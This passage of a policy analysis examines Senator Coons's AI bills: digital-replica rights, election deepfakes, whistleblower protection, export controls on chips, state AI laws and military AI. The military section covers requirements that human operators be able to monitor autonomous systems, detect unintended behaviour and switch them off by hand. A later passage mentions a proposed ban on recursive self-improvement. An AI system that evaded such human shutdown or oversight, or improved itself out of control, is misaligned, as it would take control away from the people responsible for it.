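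Clicking "I agree" could still count as a signature, because federal law generally recognizes electronic signatures. The license would also need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, so a vague clause about "all media now known or later invented" should fail, though a more carefully written clause might be valid. A studio could ask for a new license every 10 years, and the bill's limits would not apply to contracts signed before it became law.

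Many states set no such limits today, so the bill would improve some performers' position. But an exclusive license would also give the company a federal right to enforce, possibly against the performer. Complete Music Update (2026) found it interesting that EFF was raising concerns on behalf of performers when so many performers' organizations back the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it. Unlike people who click through terms of service, though, the union's members can negotiate together.

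### An uneven national standard

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who is Coons's main partner on the bill, says that America needs "one set of rules for AI" and that NO FAKES is a critical part of those rules. NetChoice replied that the 2026 bill would add a federal system on top of dozens of conflicting state systems.

NetChoice is mostly right about the text, because state laws from before the January 2025 cutoff would survive, as Donaldson (2026) explains in a law firm's analysis. A singer in Tennessee could sue under both the ELVIS Act and federal law, while a state that missed the cutoff could no longer pass a similar law for songs and films. Whether a state's law survives would depend on when it was passed, not on how good it is.

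A fully uniform standard would override Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and both of the state's senators sponsor the NO FAKES Act. Such a standard would also take rights away from people in states with stronger protection. The bill would usefully set a national minimum for these rights and limit new state rules, but companies would still need to know the law in each state.

### The committee vote

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (Manfredi, 2026) called the vote unanimous, but a voice vote doesn't record individual positions, and several senators had reservations.

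Mike Lee of Utah said the bill raised potentially significant free-speech concerns and offered to work on them with its supporters. Eric Schmitt of Missouri also raised concerns, and Cruz questioned whether the bill protected AI parody well enough. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the new version was much better but wanted more work on the duties of streaming services, game developers and platforms of different sizes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

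Coons called the bill a "real compromise." The committee adopted a manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed among the bill's supporters, without objection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) shows that Coons was to propose it for himself and Blackburn. Besides the rule on signatures and the exemption for coincidental resemblance, it excluded characters and other material that players create inside video games from the definition of user uploads, which helps with one of Padilla's concerns. The amendment did not change the notary requirement for counter-notices or protect platforms that reasonably mistake something for satire.

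### Blackburn's wider package

Blackburn was also trying to pass the bill as part of a larger package. In June her spokesperson said she was leading negotiations with the White House on combining NO FAKES with the Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification rules and limits on some state AI laws.

The package was attractive because the children's safety bill had 73 co-sponsors, and the White House and the technology industry wanted fewer state rules. But limiting state AI laws is much more controversial than protecting people's voices, and the Senate had already rejected a moratorium on those laws in 2025. Senators who supported NO FAKES might have voted against the package because of its other parts.

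Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told President Trump in an Oval Office meeting that summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. In a recording transcribed by PolitiQuote, he said it would need 60 votes and he didn't know of any Democrat who supported it. PolitiQuote identifies the bill as NO FAKES, but he was probably talking about the package, since NO FAKES has a Democratic lead sponsor and seven Democratic co-sponsors.

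### Cruz's objections

With no deal on the package, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES by itself on September 30. Cruz objected on the floor, saying the bill wasn't ready and asking whether it could apply to satire from The Onion or the AI images that Trump shares on social media. Blackburn replied that it didn't threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Cruz said he was happy to work with her, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico.

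The Onion has little to fear in court because its work is plainly satire. Trump's images are a better example, since some are jokes, some are attacks and some are hard to classify. A platform that received a complaint about one would have to decide quickly whether to remove it, and would risk losing money only if it left the image up.

Coons disagreed that the bill needed more time. He called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill" in Congress, citing its hearings, technical review, committee work and broad bipartisan support. His procedural argument is strong, since the Senate has worked on few AI bills for as long. But the counter-notice, one of the weakest parts of the bill, first appeared in May 2026, four weeks before the committee vote.

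Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law against nonconsensual sexual images, and said it was the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress. It targets a much narrower kind of harm than the NO FAKES Act, and civil liberties groups want Congress to take roughly the same approach to other deepfakes.

His second objection, on November 17, left the sponsors little time. Senate leaders could still bring the bill to the floor for a normal vote, but they would probably need 60 votes and several days of debate in a crowded December. The sponsors could also try to attach it to a bill Congress has to pass, such as a government funding bill. Either way, the House would have to agree, and its committee had not acted on the bill by late June.

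### What happens in January 2027

If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January, the committee's approval will expire. Coons could introduce the same text the next day, but the committee would have to vote on it again.

He would also need new partners. Thom Tillis, one of the four senators who released the first draft in 2023, did not run for reelection and is leaving the Senate. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, is leaving too. Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, the other two senators behind the draft, both ran for governor in 2026. A governor cannot also serve in the Senate, so Coons could be the only one of the four still there.

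The bill would keep some of its bipartisan support because eight other co-sponsors, including the Republicans Katie Britt, James Lankford and Rick Scott, hold seats that were not up for election in 2026. Cruz's seat was not up either, so Coons will probably have to negotiate with him or find the votes to proceed without him.

### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

Coons also co-sponsors a narrower deepfake bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Klobuchar leads with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. It would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The material would have to be realistic enough to mislead a reasonable person about what the candidate said or did. The candidate could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the distribution.

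The bill exempts satire and parody. Broadcasters could show a fake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question, and newspapers and online publications could use one if they stated that it was inaccurate. Unlike NO FAKES, the bill has no notice-and-takedown system.

The Senate Rules Committee approved it 9 to 2 in May 2024. Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that July, but Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025, when the Rules Committee had a new chair, Mitch McConnell, who had opposed it the year before. It will also expire in January if Congress does not pass it.

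Court rulings in California suggest the NO FAKES Act would face a serious constitutional challenge. In 2024 the state banned certain deceptive election deepfakes and required labels on satirical ones. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025, ruling that it violated the First Amendment. He had found the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. He also thought the state could fight false political speech in less restrictive ways, such as answering it with more speech.

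The federal bill avoids some of those problems. It exempts satire without requiring a label, and it lets only the candidate shown in the fake sue, while California's law also let people who received the fake sue. But the bill would still restrict political speech based on its content, so the government would have to show that no narrower law would work. The Supreme Court has held that speech does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. The bill covers both a fake recording of a candidate announcing the wrong voting date and an exaggerated attack ad, but a court would be more likely to uphold it for the recording.

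Mendez also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. That ruling is less of a threat to either of Coons's bills, since Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, a federal law, but not to the First Amendment.

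## What has Coons said and proposed about the dangers of advanced AI?

In September 2026 Coons said the United States was "actively running into a crisis" over AI. The bills he has sponsored deal with more specific problems, such as companies hiding risks, the military losing control of its own systems, and China getting American chips. None of the bills has become law. He does not appear to have proposed licensing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or requiring companies to pass a safety test before releasing it.

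### What companies know and the public does not

Coons has long complained that technology companies know far more about the harm their products do than regulators, independent researchers or the public. He repeated the point in his office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which announced a bill to protect industry insiders who report dangers. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, leads the bill, and Coons is its main Democratic sponsor.

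The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that could let a thief or a foreign government obtain a state-of-the-art system. It also covers reports that a company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong are still protected if their belief was reasonable.

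The report can go to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. The bill does not protect people who go to the press or outside researchers, so it would only indirectly help two of the groups Coons says lack information.

Suppose a company fires an engineer who earns $200,000 a year for telling a congressional committee that the company ignored evidence of a dangerous flaw. The engineer would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. If the engineer won after a year out of work, they would get the job back, $400,000 in back pay (twice the lost salary) plus interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The engineer could not sign these rights away in a nondisclosure agreement or an arbitration clause.

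Luskin, who supports the bill, gives the most detailed criticism of it in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. She wants it to cover employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules, and gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Under the bill's current wording, an engineer who reported that testing would have to show a reasonable belief that the rush broke a federal law or left a specific danger unaddressed to be protected. This gap is serious because most safety commitments by AI companies have been voluntary. Luskin also notes that the bill offers no financial rewards, which other federal programs use to encourage whistleblowers. The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in May 2025.

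Coons had earlier tried to make social media companies share internal data with researchers through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which he introduced in 2022 and 2023. University and nonprofit researchers would have applied to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have had to provide the data for approved projects. The main objection was privacy, since data can sometimes identify people even after a company removes their names. Researchers could have used the law to study how deepfakes spread, but not to examine an AI developer's tests of an unreleased model.

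Coons was more trusting when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI is a Delaware company, so it needed the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and its nonprofit parent kept the power to appoint the directors. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), he said he was "thrilled" that a nonprofit would stay in control while the company got the flexibility to compete.

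That control is weaker than it sounds, because nearly the same people sat on both boards. Coons also had a local interest in the deal, since Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. He said he looked forward to OpenAI "calling Delaware home for many years."

### Military AI

On June 8, 2026, Coons and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act. According to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Coons's office, the bill would require that human operators be able to monitor an autonomous system, detect unintended behavior and switch it off by hand. It would bar the military from using AI to make nuclear decisions or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The military would have to test AI weapons rigorously before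 fielding them and assess how higher-risk uses affect civil liberties. The bill would also order the Pentagon to use AI as much as possible.

The bill followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Coons accused the department of threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts." The word "illegal" fits mass surveillance better than autonomous weapons, since US law has no general ban on such weapons.

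A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

The court's worry applies less to Coons's bill, which would give the off switch to a military operator instead of a supplier. Jamming is a harder problem. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the operator can't switch it off, so a strict version of the rule could ban the weapons that commanders most want when communications fail. Missile defenses may also have to act faster than a person can intervene.

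The bill seems looser on weapons than Anthropic's terms. As Coons's office describes the bill, an operator must be able to stop a system but need not approve each attack. The provisions the office lists limit how the Pentagon uses AI but don't cover how it treats a supplier that says no, so they would not obviously protect another company in Anthropic's position.

If the bill expires in January, Coons could still pursue these limits by trying to attach conditions to military spending. He is the senior Democrat on the Defense Appropriations Subcommittee, and his party won control of the Senate in November.

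### China and computing power

Coons's most developed argument about AI concerns China. Frontier AI depends on skilled people, electricity and computing power, which comes from advanced chips. He told a Foreign Relations subcommittee that China had a commanding lead in talent and energy, but that its lack of computing power was "its chief, if not sole, AI vulnerability." According to his office's *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had testified that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, and Coons said American and allied companies made more than 10 million, at least 50 times as many.

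He had already made the case in a resolution he introduced with Tom Cotton on November 6, 2025. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), from Coons's office, put the US advantage in total computing power at 43 to 120 times. The wide range shows how rough such estimates are, though even the low end is a huge lead.

The resolution says that the most powerful AI models must come from American companies working in the United States. It calls on the government to give those companies priority for chips, sell American AI systems to allies, and keep the best technology from China. It would have no legal force even if the Senate adopted it. Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, recorded no progress after the resolution was introduced.

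The SAFE Chips Act, which Coons introduced in December 2025 with Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, would set binding limits on chip exports. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licenses to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chip more advanced than those it already allowed. After that, the department would have to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules. Within days of the bill's introduction, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, which the bill would have blocked because the chip was much more powerful than those Nvidia could sell there at the time.

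Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the best-known case against the limits. He argues that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei instead, which will give Chinese chipmakers the money and customers they need to catch up. American companies would lose revenue that pays for research, and the United States would lose influence over the technology the rest of the world builds on.

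Coons accepts part of this reasoning, since he wants allies to depend on American chips, cloud services and models. But he doesn't think the United States can keep China dependent in the same way. The Chinese government has pressed its own companies to avoid Nvidia chips, which suggests that it would not let them stay dependent for long even if sales were unrestricted.

The limits have not stopped China from building good models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its widely admired 2024 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. But DeepSeek's founder has said that its main problem is the chip bans, not money. "Sole vulnerability" is probably too strong, because better methods can make up for some missing chips, but computing power still matters a great deal for running models for millions of users and for trying many ideas at once.

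Smuggling is another weakness in Coons's plan. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senators also questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The SAFE Chips Act deals with licenses, which smugglers don't apply for, so it would need much better enforcement to work.

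Ricketts challenged Huang's credibility at the hearing and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Coons is not on that committee and does not appear to have commented on the hearing in the two days after it.

### State laws

Coons has opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI before Congress does. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. Coons voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis, who works with him on patents, cast the only vote to keep it. Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove it, and Coons does not appear to have played a leading part. It is hard to infer much from his vote, since 98 other senators voted the same way.

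In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Coons made his position clearer by co-sponsoring the GUARDRAILS Act of 2026, which would stop the order from taking effect. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Murphy's office, lists six Senate sponsors, all Democrats. Trump would almost certainly veto a repeal of his own order, so the bill mainly shows what its sponsors want.

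The usual argument for the moratorium is that companies would otherwise have to follow dozens of conflicting state laws, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. Coons himself worried in 2023 that AI rules could shut out small companies, and his NO FAKES Act would block some new state laws on replicas. The bill is still consistent with opposing the moratorium, because it would replace the laws it blocks with a federal right, whereas the moratorium would have left many subjects with no AI rules at all.

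Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who leads the GUARDRAILS Act, says states should be free to act while Congress works out its own rules. Coons does not seem to have said what the federal rules for frontier AI should be, or how strict they would have to be before he would let them override state safety laws such as California's.

### Frontier AI

Coons gave his strongest warning on CNN on September 14, 2026, when Kasie Hunt asked whether the country had sleepwalked into a crisis. He replied that it was running into one, and repeated his 2023 warning about Congress's failure on social media. Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026) reports that he cited calls for safeguards from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. "I think that they are scared by their own inventions," he said.

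Coons acknowledged that viewers might be skeptical of the three executives, but thought their agreement should push Congress to act. It would be odd to ignore three competitors who all say their product is dangerous, even though executives have an interest in rules that their smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

He named three harms in the interview: higher electricity bills, strained water supplies, and job losses that enrich the heads of AI companies. He hoped Congress would respond "before we have a disaster on our hands," but Raw Story's account does not describe the disaster or a law to prevent it. On the same day, Trump dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the warnings had met with political intransigence in Washington.

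Other senators have been more specific:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported.
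- Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar tried to negotiate a bipartisan safety bill, but their talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wants a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a letter to the Democratic leadership (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also asked for outside evaluation of AI models and wanted the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves. Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

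Coons appears to have taken no public position on the Sanders ban, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or the select committee. He also appears to have taken none on licensing, which Altman recommended in front of him in May 2023, or on mandatory testing before release. His military bill would require testing, but only of systems the Pentagon wants to use.

### Winning the race and keeping it safe

Coons treats speed and safety as compatible. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology companies that uses advanced AI to find and fix security flaws in important software. He welcomed it as a landmark in the AI race. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing* (2026), he asked Congress for "clear rules" that would support innovation and stop people from using AI to threaten Americans. He also wanted the military to adopt the technology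 with "necessary guardrails."

Guarding against some dangers also helps the United States compete. Protecting employees who report that a rival government could steal a model makes Americans safer and helps preserve the country's lead. Soldiers are more likely to use a weapon they can switch off. Coons also argues that bullying companies over safeguards makes them less willing to work with the military, which would help China.

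Coons takes a similar approach to data centers. His office says the Liquid Cooling for AI Act, his bill with Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick, would help the centers run advanced chips while managing the strain on utilities. That could reduce the electricity each calculation uses, but total use could still rise if companies keep building as fast as Coons wants.

The two goals conflict when making a model safe would take extra time. Export limits could help, because a country with a large lead can delay a risky model and still stay ahead. But the SAFE Chips Act would not require American companies to use their lead that way, and the resolution with Cotton calls China's effort to close the gap "a clear and imminent threat." A senator who took that literally would find it hard to support even a six-month delay. Coons has not said how much of the lead he would give up for safety.
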